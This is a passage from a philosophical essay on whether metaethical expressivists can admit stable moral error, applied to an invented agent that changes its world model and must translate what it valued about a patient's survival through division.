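An agent need not do everything its standards permit. Ridge compares the agent to a person who is legally permitted to scream, although obeying the law would not lead them to do so. He does not rely on this point to solve the problem, although it may look sufficient. An agent that thinks M is stable thinks its standards will continue to permit confidence in M. Since people should proportion their beliefs to the evidence, no acceptable standard permits both confidence and a lack of confidence on the same evidence. The agent therefore contradicts itself if it has the same evidence in mind when it calls M stable and when it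 admits that M might be mistaken.

Ridge's solution is that calling M stable and admitting that M might be mistaken involve different ranges of possibilities. The first is a claim about what would happen if the agent learned more and thought harder, so it concerns only possibilities close to the actual world. The second covers everything the agent has not ruled out with certainty, however remote. Similarly, a person can be confident that a pen would fall if they dropped it and still allow that it could fail to fall. An agent might be confident that it would keep M after talking to everyone who has ever divided, and still allow that there could be an argument against M that it cannot yet imagine.

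A critic can block this reply by strengthening the notion of stability. Ridge calls a belief hyper-stable if no possible series of improving changes could overturn it, and he grants that an expressivist who is certain that a belief is hyper-stable cannot add that it might be mistaken. But he thinks nobody should be so certain about a substantive question of value. Able philosophers have defended nihilism, the view that nothing is good, so anyone who gives it no chance is already smug, expressivist or not. Bex-Priestley replies that Ridge has used "smug" for two different faults. One is being too certain of an opinion. The other, which Egan had in mind, is claiming an immunity that other people lack, and a realist could be far too certain without claiming that.

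Gamester objects more directly that Ridge has explained how someone can think that a belief is stable and that it could be mistaken, but not how they can think that it could be both at once. A pen that would fall could fail to fall, but it could not do both. If for M to be mistaken is just for it not to survive improvement, then there is no possibility, near or remote, in which M is both stable and mistaken.

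Some invented numbers make the objection easier to see. Two agents are each 90 per cent confident that M is stable. One understands the fear of error as the fear of instability, and the other is a realist. They might divide their confidence as follows:

| Possibility | Fear of instability | Realist |
|---|---|---|
| M is stable and correct | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| M is stable and mistaken | 0 | 0.10 |
| M is unstable and correct | 0 | 0.02 |
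| M is unstable and mistaken | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The agent in the middle column can say, with Ridge, "I think M is stable, but it might be mistaken." All its doubt about M comes from the 10 per cent chance that M is unstable. The realist also thinks M might be mistaken even if it is stable. An agent that suspected its model had left out bodies would need this further doubt, which Ridge's account does not allow.

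### Accepting the immunity

Bex-Priestley accepts that expressivists cannot have this doubt, and thinks they are better off without it. Someone who isn't certain that any of their judgements is stable can still ask what would follow if one were. Bex-Priestley argues that an expressivist has to answer that the judgement would be true, because denying this would mean thinking that it might not survive the changes that, by hypothesis, it would survive. The expressivist is therefore committed to what Bex-Priestley calls the Anti-Realist Conditional, which a realist would reject: necessarily, if my judgement is stable, then it is true.

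Given the conditional, an expressivist can restore consistency by giving up either Fundamental Fallibility or No Smugness. Giving up Fundamental Fallibility means holding that nobody's stable beliefs are false. This might be because everyone would eventually agree if they improved enough, so that even Caligula would welcome some change that led him away from cruelty, or because Caligula's stable belief is true for him. Bex-Priestley finds neither suggestion believable and gives up No Smugness instead.

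Accepting the conditional changes little in practice, although it sounds arrogant. An expressivist who accepts it can still doubt every one of their opinions, since any of them might turn out to be unstable. They can also learn from experience that most people are as capable of correcting themselves as the expressivist is. They give up only the thought that they have a false belief which nothing they would call an improvement could correct. Bex-Priestley counts this as an advantage over realism, because a realist has to explain why people like us have access to the moral facts and people like Caligula do not. An expressivist does not need to answer a sceptic who says they might be a hopeless inquirer, because they cannot coherently regard themselves as one.

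Suppose the clinic's customer, who is now content with A, learns that everyone who visits the clinic comes out preferring A, whatever they thought when they went in. The customer will probably want to check how it came to prefer A. It regards such a check as an improvement, and it may give up A as a result, so it can fear that A is mistaken in just the way Blackburn described. Suspicions that have some basis usually give people something to investigate, which supports Bex-Priestley's view that the loss is small.

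But the clinic may also have changed what the customer treats as evidence. If so, when the customer hears that every visitor comes to prefer A, it takes this as a recommendation of the clinic and wants no further check. A is then stable, and the conditional implies that A is true. The customer is reassured because the clinic changed it so thoroughly, and only other people can now say that it is mistaken. Before the visit, the customer could have said that it would be mistaken if it came out like this, because people judge a possible future self by the standards they have now. Ridge makes the same point about a future self whose convictions have become hyper-stable.

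There is also a problem when two expressivists disagree. Suppose one has adopted A and the other M, both translations are stable, and neither agent regards the other's outlook as worse than its own, perhaps because one is better informed and the other more coherent. Each can reason that if its own translation is stable, it is correct. Since A and M disagree about division, each must conclude that the other cannot reach the truth. Gamester thinks Bex-Priestley is half right about such judgements. An agent that considers Caligula's outlook worse than its own can give a reason for thinking that he is open to errors that it is not open to. When neither agent considers the other's outlook worse, each can "justify" claiming this exemption only on the ground that the outlook is its own.

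Critics also object that if stable judgements are always true, expressivists seem to have accepted a form of ideal observer theory, on which the right act is the one that an improved version of oneself would approve of. That theory is disputed in ethics, and an account of what moral judgements are should not force anyone to accept it. Bex-Priestley can reply that the conditional does not explain why a judgement is true. Division might be worse than survival because of what it does to Ana and her daughter, and the agent's approval need not be part of the reason. Even so, the agent has to accept, without learning anything about Ana, that its stable judgements would match the truth about her.

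### Humility and the distant Others

Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, asks what is wrong with being smug. He treats smugness as a vice in conversation. The opposite vice is moral pusillanimity, having so little confidence that one abandons one's convictions as soon as anyone objects. The virtue between them is humility combined with cautious confidence. Lenman admits to being quite smug about torture. He rarely wonders whether wanton cruelty might be all right, and he doubts that he should, although he knows that many people in the past were equally sure of beliefs he rejects.

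Lenman thinks people argue about values because they have to live together. On his view, they owe each other reciprocity, which means that nobody should demand more openness to persuasion than they are ready to show. An expressivist can easily meet this requirement. Lenman also thinks that fundamental disagreement between human beings is rare, and that people who argue normally presuppose that their own disagreement is not fundamental.

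Lenman imagines the Others, clever creatures on a remote planet whose moral beliefs strike us as alien and perhaps horrible. Asked whether they are wrong, he answers, "Not really, they are just very different", because we have no prospect of forming a community with them and so no point in calling them mistaken. He draws here on Gibbard, who claimed only a modest objectivity for value judgements. Responding to Sharon Street, Gibbard distinguished vast realism, which treats those judgements as indicators of independent facts, from tempered realism, which only gives standards for when to trust them. He said quasi-realists need to imitate only the tempered kind. Lenman concludes that isolation from the moral truth is not a real possibility for an expressivist to worry about, and that people should worry instead about being isolated from each other.

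Gamester objects that the Others might travel to Earth, and then we could no longer shrug off our disagreement with them. Even while they stay away, anyone who disagrees with them seems committed to thinking that somebody is wrong, unless moral truth is relative.

An agent whose ontology has changed many times may end up as remote from its first self as the Others are from us. If the first agent could see what its successor would do, it might be unable to find any argument that the successor would accept. Yet the successor will be in charge of Ana's care, so the first agent has good reason to ask whether the later translation would be a mistake, and by its own standards it can answer that it would. Lenman's advice is more helpful to agents that can still talk to each other. If a follower of A and a follower of M have to decide together whether Ana should divide, each should be as ready to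 change its mind as it expects the other to be. This tells them how to hold the discussion, but it does not enable either of them to think that its own translation may be both stable and mistaken.

In 2015, Horgan and Timmons replied to Egan with the familiar principle that a person may reasonably keep their view when someone equally competent disagrees. They concluded that it is not smug to prefer one's own judgement in a fundamental disagreement. Gamester answers that a person who keeps their view should still allow that the other might be right, and Egan had argued that an expressivist cannot allow this.

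Horgan and Timmons also argued that the worry about stable error belongs to metaethics rather than to ordinary moral thought, which is all quasi-realists promised to preserve. This is partly right, because "stable" is a philosopher's term. But a person with no philosophical training who is deciding whether to let Ana divide can still wonder whether they have a blind spot they will never discover, and this thought may affect what they do.

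Gamester suggests a related way to make room for the worry, which is that an expressivist need not be certain of expressivism. If non-naturalist realism is true instead, there are independent facts about value, and a stable translation might not match them. The expressivist can therefore grant that M may be stable and mistaken if expressivism is false, but still cannot raise the doubt on the assumption that expressivism is true. Gamester sees no reason why expressivists should try to make room for it on that assumption, since taking it seriously would undermine ordinary inquiry into values.

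### Doubt as indecision

Beddor tries to explain how an expressivist can admit an error that no improvement would reveal. He drops the idea that to fear being mistaken is to fear what an improved self would think. He attributes that idea to Blackburn, to Horgan and Timmons, and to Garrett Lam's *Making Quasi-Realists Admit of Fundamental Moral Fallibility* (2020), and treats Ridge's account as a variant of it. Mark Schroeder gives a reason to doubt the idea that doesn't depend on Egan's problem. Expressivists insist that "Eating meat is not wrong" differs in meaning from "I would not disapprove of eating meat if I were an ideal agent", because only the second reports something about the speaker. It would be strange if adding "might" to each sentence made them equivalent.

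Beddor starts instead with a general account of "might". On this account, a person who says that it might be raining expresses some confidence, however small, that it is raining, rather than describing anyone's evidence. If the same is true in ethics, then "I believe eating meat is wrong, but I might be mistaken" expresses a belief held without certainty, and involves no thought about improvement. "Even if my belief survives every improvement, it might be mistaken" then expresses conditional uncertainty, that is, some confidence that eating meat is not wrong, on the assumption that the belief is stable. That is a coherent state of mind, so Beddor's reply allows an agent to think that its stable translation may be mistaken.

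The difference from Bex-Priestley's position can affect what an agent does. Suppose an agent has ruled out every translation except A and M, and must again decide whether to pay 1 to save Ana by dividing her. Paying has a net value of 0.8 if A is right and −0.1 if M is right. If the agent weighs these values by its confidence in A and M (which Beddor does not assume), it should pay whenever its confidence in A is above 1/9.

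Now suppose the agent becomes 95 per cent confident that M is stable. If it accepts that stable judgements are true, it can be at most 5 per cent confident of A. Paying then has an expected value of at most 0.05 × 0.8 − 0.95 × 0.1 = −0.055, so it refuses. An agent that follows Beddor might instead think there is a 20 per cent chance that A is right even if M is stable. Its confidence in A is then at least 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. The expected value of paying is at least 0.19 × 0.8 − 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.071, so it pays and Ana lives.

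All this depends on whether an expressivist can make sense of being 20 per cent confident in a value judgement. Michael Smith pointed out that such judgements come in degrees in two ways, since a person can be fairly sure that an act is very wrong, or very sure that it is slightly wrong. If a moral judgement were simply disapproval, the strength of that disapproval could not represent both. Beddor borrows a solution from Gibbard and Andrew Sepielli. On their view, judging an act wrong means having a practical attitude towards reactions such as blame. The severity of the blame represents how wrong the person takes the act to be, while the firmness of their plan to blame represents how sure they are.

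Beddor offers two accounts of what it is to plan to a certain degree. On the first, a plan is a kind of belief about what one will do that also disposes one to do it, and the degree is one's confidence in that belief. The second account develops Michael Bratman's theory of intention. On this account, a plan is a set of dispositions, including a disposition not to reopen the question of what to do, and the degree depends on the proportion of relevant cases in which the person would show those dispositions. Beddor sketches an argument by Simon Goldstein that degrees of this second kind should obey the laws of probability, but admits that much of the argument is debatable.

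An agent that doubts a stable translation is then in a state of conditional indecision. Even assuming that M would survive every improvement, it is not fully committed to acting by M. Beddor compares this to the state of someone who knows every fact about being a surgeon and being a philosopher but still feels torn between the two careers. But that person may think that neither choice would be a mistake and that they simply have to pick one. If the agent's doubt about M were like this, it would be closer to Gibbard's permissive plan than to a fear of being wrong.

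An expressivist can use Gibbard's own apparatus to repair the comparison. Once the agent has ruled out the permissive plan, it is committed to saying that A or M is mistaken, but it can remain undecided about which, even while supposing that M would never lose its appeal. This gives the expressivist most of what Egan said they could not have. It also lets the agent doubt its own stable translation in the same way that it doubts another agent's. Only an agent that is certain of M can't have this doubt, and a realist who is certain of M can't consistently add that M might be mistaken either.

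This helps less with the agent that has forgotten about bodies, which cannot be torn between M and a translation that distinguishes Ana from the stranger because its model has no terms for such a translation. It can still hold M with less than full commitment. On the account of planning as a set of dispositions, this would mean that it is sometimes ready to reopen the question of how to value a continuer, even with no rival answer in mind. It might keep its old records of who had which body, although it now thinks them worthless, in case a later model gives it a reason to consult them.

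## Correctness as agreement among improved outlooks

Beddor explains what an agent is thinking when it doubts M, but not what would make M mistaken. In *Fallibility without Facts*, Gamester tries to explain what makes value judgements correct without relying on facts about value. Gamester does not discuss ontology change, so the examples about Ana apply the theory to a new subject.

### What deflationism leaves out

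On a crude theory, a value judgement is correct if and only if the speaker agrees with it. An expressivist can state this theory without mentioning facts about value, but it implies that no speaker is ever wrong. Gamester argues that deflationism does no better, because it only lets speakers restate what they already think. Deflationists have little ground to object, since they hold that talk of truth and fact explains nothing.

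Valencia Pacheco (2023), in *Expressivism and Moral Epistemology*, also finds deflationism too thin, and proposes stability as a stand-in for truth. On this account, the job of a moral judgement is to help end deliberation. Suppose someone judges that racial discrimination is permissible, and can see that the judgement depends on a morally arbitrary distinction. They know that an obvious improvement to their outlook would remove the judgement, so it cannot settle for them what to do. A judgement that no improvement would remove does not have this defect. This gives expressivists a reason to care about stability, but they still need to say whose improvements count, and what to conclude when different improvements lead to different judgements.

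### Where improvement can lead

Gamester begins with a person's normative outlook, which includes all their value judgements and also their higher-order norms about what makes one outlook better than another. To inquire into values is to try to improve one's outlook by one's own standards. Those standards are part of the outlook, so they may change along the way. Four definitions follow:

- An outlook x is **accessible** from an outlook y if a series of steps leads from y to x, and each step is an improvement by the standards of the outlook it starts from.
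- The **improvement set** of an outlook contains the outlook itself and every outlook accessible from it.
- An outlook is a **stable-point** for a judgement if it includes the judgement and so does every outlook accessible from it.
- A set of outlooks **favours** a judgement if every outlook in the set either is a stable-point for that judgement or can reach one.

Accessibility uses what Ridge called the each-stage reading of improvement, so a person can reach an outlook they would have rejected at the start.

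In the first version of the theory, a judgement is determinately correct if the improvement set of one's own outlook favours it, and determinately incorrect if the set favours its contradictory. Suppose an agent accepts M at present. It would like to spend a week with a sick continuer and to read the case histories of people who have divided:

| Outlook | Translation accepted | Steps the agent would then count as improvements |
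|---|---|---|
| 1. Now | M | to 2 or 3 |
| 2. After the week with the sick continuer | A | to 4 |
| 3. After reading the case histories | undecided | to 4 |
| 4. After both | A | none |

The improvement set contains all four outlooks. Outlooks 2 and 4 are stable-points for A, and the other two can each reach one of them, so the set favours A. A is therefore determinately correct and the agent is now mistaken, although it would deny this. It is mistaken because its own standards would lead it to A.

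A small change to the case removes this result. Suppose reading the case histories first could convince the agent that feelings aroused at a bedside are a bias. It could then move from outlook 3 to a fifth outlook, in which it accepts M and no further change would count as an improvement. The agent cannot reach a stable-point for A from outlook 5, or one for M from outlook 2 or 4. The set favours neither translation, so neither is determinately correct. The agent would be content with whichever translation it ended up accepting, but which one that was might depend only on whether it went to the hospital or the archive first. Gamester remarks that a person in this position might as well flip a coin on that one question.

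The theory allows inquiry to continue forever, as long as the agent's verdict on A eventually stops changing. A cycle of revisions is not always a problem either. An agent might keep moving from M to A and back by steps that each seem reasonable. If some way out of the cycle leads to lasting acceptance of A, and no way out leads anywhere else, then every outlook in the cycle can reach a stable-point for A and the set favours A.

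### Counting other people's outlooks

The first version gives one person's outlook special status because it is theirs, which invites Egan's charge of smugness. Gamester answers the charge by pooling improvement sets. A pool of two sets favours a judgement only if both sets do, so neither person's outlook gets special status.

A pool of everyone's sets would include Caligula's, and then hardly anything would be determinately correct. Gamester therefore includes only reasonable outlooks. Gamester's own opinion is that an outlook is reasonable if it is no worse than one's own by one's own standards. But anyone's opinion about who is reasonable may be mistaken too, so the final version depends on what a person would think after improvement:

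1. Take every outlook that the person's improvement set favours calling reasonable.
2. Pool the improvement sets of those outlooks.
3. A judgement is determinately correct if the pool favours it, and determinately incorrect if the pool favours its contradictory.

Suppose an agent's own set favours A. If every other outlook that its improved self would call reasonable also leads to A, then A is determinately correct. If one of them leads permanently to M, it is indeterminate whether A or M is correct. A Caligula whose set favours B makes no difference, as long as the agent's improved self would not call him reasonable.

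Gamester (2025), in *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness*, restates the theory more simply. An answer to a question of value is determinately right if it is the only stable answer open to any reasonable inquirer. The paper leaves it to its readers to say who is reasonable. It also distinguishes more kinds of result, which apply to A as follows:

| Where the reasonable outlooks can end up for good | Verdict on A |
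|---|---|
| Only in accepting A | determinately correct |
| Only in rejecting A | determinately incorrect |
| Some in accepting A, others in rejecting it | indeterminate |
| Only in having no view, or they never settle | indeterminate |
| Some in accepting A, others in having no view | indeterminate whether it is indeterminate |

If A is correct, its stability is not what makes division better than ordinary survival, because Gamester leaves the question of what makes an act right or wrong to ethics. In the later paper, Gamester also treats the theory of determinacy as part of ethics, so an expressivist can reject that theory without giving up expressivism.

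### How an agent can earn the word "correct"

An expressivist who accepts the theory can sometimes call one translation correct and the others mistaken, but must establish this separately for each case. Suppose every reasonable outlook can reach a lasting verdict, which is A for some and M for the rest, and an agent must decide how much to pay for the operation that will save Ana by dividing her. If the price is below 0.9, A and M both support paying, so paying is determinately right and B, which requires the agent to refuse, is determinately wrong. If the price is between 0.9 and 1.8, A and M disagree, so there is no determinate answer.

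Gibbard's theory sets the same limits for an undecided agent, but settling on A would commit that agent to paying 1. On Gamester's theory, settling on A does not make paying 1 determinately right, because other reasonable outlooks still end in M.

To claim that A is determinately correct, the agent needs evidence about many outlooks. It could ask whether people who used to prefer M changed their minds after meeting someone who had divided, and whether any well-informed people moved the other way. It could also look for something that M's remaining defenders have overlooked. The claim would fail if there were even one reasonable outlook that no improvement could shift from M, but the existence of such an outlook is also hard to prove, since someone who has resisted every argument so far may accept the next. The agent will often have good grounds for rejecting B but only weak grounds for choosing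 between A and M.

### What it is for a translation to be indeterminate

Baima (2014), in *The Problem of Ethical Vagueness for Expressivism*, argues that expressivists cannot adequately account for vagueness in ethics. If that is right, they cannot use "indeterminate" as a verdict on A and M. Gamester agrees that vagueness is a difficulty for expressivists and discusses Miriam Schoenfield's example of Darryl, who is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. Darryl may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and it is unclear whether he may look away for thirty seconds. Calling this indeterminate goes beyond being unsure, because a person can be unsure how much cash is in their wallet and still be confident that there is a definite amount.

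On Gamester's account, to call such a question indeterminate is to judge that, given the correct normative principles, all the descriptive facts together do not warrant an answer. This is itself a value judgement, so expressivists can explain it as they explain others. An agent would be making such a judgement if it knew everything about Ana's two continuers and still thought that nothing favoured either A or M over the other.

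In *Vagueness as Indecision*, MacFarlane gives another expressivist account, modelled on Gibbard's, in which vagueness is indecision about where to draw lines. An agent could presumably end its indecision between A and M by picking one. If Gamester is right, picking one would not make the matter determinate, just as Darryl could not make thirty seconds clearly permissible by deciding that it was.

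Indeterminacy is also different from permission. Under Gibbard's permissive plan, paying 1 and refusing to pay are equally acceptable. If the choice between A and M is indeterminate, it is indeterminate whether refusing is acceptable, so the agent has no assurance that it may let Ana die. Gamester does not settle what to think in such a case. The agent might be free to judge arbitrarily, or it might have to suspend judgement, but even then it must either pay or refuse.

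How valuable division is and whether Ana survives it are also different questions. Williams (2014), in *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival*, examines a debate between Parfit and David Lewis about what matters in survival. Lewis argued that if personal identity is indeterminate, caring about identity and caring about psychological connections can amount to the same thing. An agent persuaded by Lewis would still have to decide how much a second continuer adds. It might think that Ana's survival is indeterminate but that division is determinately better than her death, because A and M agree that it is better.

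### Too little error and too much indeterminacy

The theory implies that no improvement set of a reasonable outlook can favour a determinately incorrect judgement. Critics may say this leaves too little room for error. Gamester again replies that an expressivist needs to allow for such an error only if expressivism is false.

Pooling reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose an agent's own set favours M, and its outlook is one of the reasonable ones. The pool then includes outlooks that nothing could shift from M, so it cannot favour rejecting M. If the agent discovers reasonable opponents, M may go from determinately correct to indeterminate, but it cannot become determinately incorrect. The agent that has forgotten about bodies can therefore think, at most, that someone who still distinguishes bodies is reasonable, which would make it indeterminate whether a stranger with a copy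 of Ana's memories is worth 0.9.

The customer of the clinic that sells the operation may not even reach that point. If no change it would welcome could lead it to regard the clinic's critics as reasonable, it leaves them out of the pool and concludes that A is determinately correct. Gamester argues that nobody can consistently object to this exclusion. The customer ought to accept any compelling argument that the critics are reasonable, so such an argument would show that the customer's improvement set favours calling them reasonable.

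This reply seems too quick. The improvement set depends on what the customer would count as an improvement, and the clinic may have left the customer with no standard that would lead it to listen to the argument. In that case, it is the critics who judge that the customer ought to listen, and they can do so by excluding the customer from their own pool. The theory puts people who respect each other's outlooks on an equal footing but does little for those who don't, as Gamester accepts.

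Two agents may also permanently disagree about whether a third party, such as the clinic's director, is reasonable. If the first agent counts the second as reasonable, both agents' sets go into the pool, and it is indeterminate whether the director is reasonable. Otherwise, the first agent's verdict on the director can stand. Gamester sees no harm in the indeterminacy, because there is no reason to expect a sharp boundary between reasonable and unreasonable outlooks. But if only the director's outlook leads to M, it will also be unclear whether A is determinately correct.

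The opposite complaint is that the theory makes too many questions indeterminate. Many seemingly reasonable people disagree persistently about abortion, euthanasia and eating meat. Gamester answers that persistent disagreement is not enough to make a question indeterminate. Someone who never changes their mind is at a stable-point only if no series of improvements could change it. Gamester suspects that every defence of eating meat ultimately depends on some lack of information, sensitivity or coherence, and says that anyone who came to doubt this should become less confident that eating meat is determinately wrong.

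If no amount of good inquiry would bring some reasonable people to agree, a realist has to say that some of them can never find the truth. Gamester thinks it less troubling to say that there is no determinate truth for them to find. Gamester also says that if the theory yields too much indeterminacy, one can apply a stricter standard of reasonableness. But an agent that excluded M's defenders merely because they prevented A from being correct would again be favouring its own view.

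A change of ontology makes this complaint more serious, because lasting disagreement may become more common. People who argue about meat can test their principles on familiar cases of cruelty and hunger. A, M and B agree on every case of survival that the old model could describe, so agents that disagree about division have fewer shared convictions to argue from.

### Standards that need translating too

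A further objection, which does not come from Gamester's critics, concerns the standards of improvement. A person's higher-order norms and the non-normative facts are together supposed to determine whether one outlook is better than another. Gamester assumes in a footnote that being informed, sensitive, imaginative, mature and coherent are non-normative features of an outlook. But an agent that changes its ontology describes the non-normative facts in new terms, so it may have to translate its higher-order norms as well as its values.

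Suppose an agent's only higher-order norm is that an outlook is better if its holder has listened to more of the people concerned. Counting people was easy in the old model. In the new one, the agent could count either continuers or original people. If it counts original people, listening to one of Ana's continuers is enough to have listened to Ana. Suppose also that there are only two outlooks. In outlook X, the agent has listened to one of Ana's continuers and accepts M. In outlook Y, it has listened to both and accepts A.

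| Restated norm | People heard in X | People heard in Y | Improvement set of X | Translation favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count continuers | 1 | 2 | X and Y | A |
| Count original people | 1 | 1 | X only | M |

Under the first restatement, listening to the second continuer is an improvement and leads to A. Under the second, the agent gains nothing by listening and may stay with M. So the agent must translate its norm before it can use Gamester's theory to evaluate translations of its values, and in this case how it translates the norm determines how it translates the values. It cannot use the theory to choose the restatement either. "Count continuers" would be determinately correct if the outlooks in the agent's improvement set favoured it, but the agent cannot tell which outlooks belong to the set until it has chosen a restatement.

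Neurath's ship suggests the reply that an agent with several higher-order norms could rely on some of them while it restates the others. Logical consistency does not depend on how anyone counts people, so the agent can keep that norm unchanged. But A, M and B are all consistent. A stronger norm of coherence, such as treating like cases alike, could help the agent choose between them, but only after it had decided whether one continuer and two are like cases. The norms that need no translation may therefore be too weak to decide between A, M and B.

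Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, describes a closely related problem, which Bad Guy's rival use of "ought" also raises. Anyone who asks which "ought" they ought to use already relies on one of them. Eklund argues that expressivism offers no special solution. If proper inquiry determines what is true, something still has to explain why all proper inquirers would reach the same results, and Eklund finds no explanation that only an expressivist could give.

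Gamester's theory does not require reasonable inquirers to reach the same results, because it treats lasting disagreement between them as indeterminacy. The drawback is that a translation can be determinately correct only if the reasonable outlooks happen to converge on it. After an ontology change, their convergence may depend on how each agent has restated its standards. Crispin Wright, quoted by Valencia Pacheco, observed that a similar standard for truth "supplies no external norm" by which to measure a practice's ordinary standards. An agent that doubts its restated norms therefore cannot check them against anything independent of its norms.

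One possible repair is to apply the theory under every acceptable restatement of the higher-order norms, and to call a judgement determinately correct only if all of them favour it. In the example, neither A nor M would pass. But both require the agent to pay 0.5 to save Ana, so paying would still be determinately right and B would still be a mistake. The agent would have to decide which restatements are acceptable. For example, it could restate its norm so that people who have divided do not count at all, and this version would agree with the old norm about everyone who has never divided. To exclude it, the agent would have to argue that this version is a different norm from the old one, or a bad one.

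## Whether sameness of value is itself a normative question

Anyone who says that a restated norm differs from the old one is making a claim about what the old one meant. So is an agent that says A preserves what it used to value in Ana's survival. Gibbard's *Meaning and Normativity* (2012) implies that such claims are themselves normative. They seem purely factual, even if the question of what to value now is not. If they are, an expressivist can check a translation against the old value much as a historian checks a reading of an old letter.

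### Three readings of an old word

W. V. Quine gave the classic reason for doubting that sameness of meaning is a fact. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist among people who say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The linguist could translate this as either "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part" by adjusting how they translated words like "same". Quine argued that rival manuals of translation could fit everything the speakers were disposed to say, and concluded that no fact makes one manual right and the others wrong.

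A, M and B all fit everything the agent said and did with the word "survival" before it heard of division. They are not quite like Quine's translation manuals, which also fit all of a speaker's dispositions, because the agent may already have been disposed to react in a certain way to hearing about division. But it may have had several such dispositions. It might have spoken in line with A if it had first met a sick continuer whose recovery M counts as worthless, and in line with M if it had first pictured five faint continuers. Someone still has to judge which reaction shows what the word meant and which was a mistake.

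Saul Kripke raised a similar problem about arithmetic in 1982. Someone who has added only small numbers has followed the rule for "plus", but also the rule for "quus", an invented function that gives the same answers for small numbers and different ones for large. Kripke argued that what a person means by "plus" determines how they ought to answer next, which may differ from how they will answer. Gibbard built his theory of meaning on this idea.

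### Meaning as a matter of which sentences to accept

According to Horwich's *Obligations of Meaning* (2022), Gibbard held that a claim about what someone's word means is equivalent to a set of claims about which sentences containing that word they ought to accept. For example, if a person means by "nothing" what English speakers mean by it, they ought not to accept both "Snow is white" and "Nothing is white". The "ought" concerns what their evidence supports, so a bribe to call snow black doesn't change it.

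Gibbard then read this "ought", like every other, as expressing a plan. Morton (2014) extracts a formula for sameness of meaning in *Skookumchuck, Kiidk'yaas, Gibbard*, a review of the book. Another person's sentence means the same as mine if, over a wide enough range of circumstances, I plan to accept their sentence, should I be in their position, exactly when I plan to accept mine on the same evidence. Gibbard agreed with Horwich that a word's meaning may consist in a natural tendency to use it in a certain way. But he thought people have to plan in order to judge which tendency that is, just as they do to judge what being the thing to do consists in.

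Gibbard applied the theory to a real change of world model. Newtonian physicists had one word, "mass", where special relativity distinguishes rest mass from relativistic mass, which grows with speed. An object with a rest mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms at 60 per cent of the speed of light. At the speeds Newtonians could measure, the two are practically equal. Horwich holds that it is indeterminate which of them the old word meant. Gibbard (2022), replying to his critics in *Meaning, Decision, and Norms*, interpreted this verdict as advice to Newtonians not to settle which sentences about "mass" to accept for cases where the two quantities differ. He thought it might be good advice, but he had heard knowledgeable people firmly defend each of the other answers. On his theory, these people can know all the same physics and history and still disagree, because they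 have different plans for using the old word.

### No factual test of fidelity

Gibbard did not apply this theory to the translation of values, but it can be extended to them in a few steps. Someone who tells the agent "A preserves what you valued" is claiming that the agent's old word "survival" meant what "total continuity" means in the new model. By Morton's formula, the speaker is expressing a plan for being in the old agent's position, which is to accept "This outcome contains more survival than that one" exactly when they would accept "This outcome contains more total continuity than that one" on the same evidence.

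Which translations pass depends on the circumstances the plan covers. If it covers only those that the old model could describe, A, M and B all pass, since they agree on every such case. "Survival" would then be synonymous with three expressions that are not synonymous with each other. Morton makes a similar objection with the sentences "God's favourite composer is Bach" and "God's favourite composer is Mozart". If no evidence bears on either, the formula seems to count them as synonyms. To distinguish A from M and B, the plan must also cover how to use the old word after learning that two continuers have woken up. Past use of the word doesn't settle that, so anyone who calls A faithful has to plan for that case.

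If Gibbard is right, the agent cannot first establish as pure fact that A is faithful and then decide whether to remain faithful. It is a fact that de Blanc's algorithm finds one map with a smaller divergence than another. But to say that this map preserves the agent's goal is to adopt a plan for using the words in which the agent stated the goal, which is different from adopting a plan to pursue it.

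The point also affects what an agent can learn from its own commitments. An agent that planned to pay for Ana's survival whatever else was true seemed already committed to paying if she survived with half a brain. That conclusion assumed that waking up with half a brain counts as what the agent had called "survival". On Gibbard's later theory, this assumption is itself a plan, so someone can reject it without overlooking any fact about the earlier agent.

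### Two heirs

In *Verbal Disagreement and Semantic Plans*, Kocurek adapts Gibbard's hyperplans to language. A semantic plan is an intention to interpret words in a certain way. A semantic hyperplan is a complete plan that gives every word an interpretation for every way the world might be. Two people disagree verbally when one accepts a sentence and the other rejects it because they interpret it differently. In Kocurek's main example, two people dispute whether Pluto is a planet, although both know everything about Pluto and about how astronomers use the word "planet".

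The same model fits an invented dispute about Ana. Her father left his money to Lena and Tomas, and asked them to secure as much survival for her as they could. Surgeons offer to divide Ana, who would otherwise certainly survive intact. Lena says that division would give Ana more survival, and Tomas denies it. To find out what kind of disagreement this is, Kocurek would check whether it ends when either of them adopts the other's interpretation. The table applies this check to three versions of the case, in which any continuer has continuity 0.9:

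| Lena's interpretation and belief | Tomas's interpretation and belief | If Lena adopts his interpretation | If Tomas adopts hers | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, two continuers | M, two continuers | it ends | it ends | wholly verbal |
| A, two continuers | A, one continuer | it continues | it continues | wholly factual |
| A, two continuers | M, one continuer | it ends | it continues | partly verbal |

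In the last version, Tomas thinks the operation will leave only one continuer. He would therefore rate it at 0.9, below intact survival, even if he interpreted "survival" as Lena does.

The heirs might instead share a plan to use "survival" as Ana's father would have used it if he had known about division, but disagree about what he would have said. Kocurek offers two definitions that classify this case differently. The first counts the disagreement as verbal, because the heirs end up with different interpretations. The second counts it as factual, because they have the same plan and differ only about the father. The second definition therefore allows a factual test of fidelity among people who have already agreed whose usage to follow. The heirs could read his letters and question his friends. But if Lena plans to follow his likely first reaction and Tomas plans to follow the view he would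 have reached after a year's thought, such evidence cannot settle which plan they should adopt.

Kocurek's model does not depend on Gibbard's theory of meaning. It concerns what a speaker means by a word, which the speaker can choose. Kocurek treats the meaning of a word in a community's language as at least partly a matter of fact, which people can often look up in a dictionary. So someone who thinks there is a plain fact about what the father meant can still use the model to describe how the heirs plan to speak now.

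### Why the dispute need not be idle

Lena and Tomas could give up the word "survival". They would then agree that division yields more total continuity and that intact survival yields a higher maximum. Their argument may seem to have been only about a label.

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, explain why such arguments can matter. In a metalinguistic negotiation, as they call it, people argue about how a word should be used by using it in competing ways, usually without mentioning that the word is at issue. One example is a policy debate about whether waterboarding is torture. One speaker follows the United Nations, which counts any infliction of severe suffering to obtain information or to punish. The other follows a former practice of the US Justice Department, which required pain at the level of death, organ failure or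 permanent impairment of a significant body function. Each says something true in their own sense of the word, but they still disagree about which sense to use, because laws and moral judgements depend on what people call torture.

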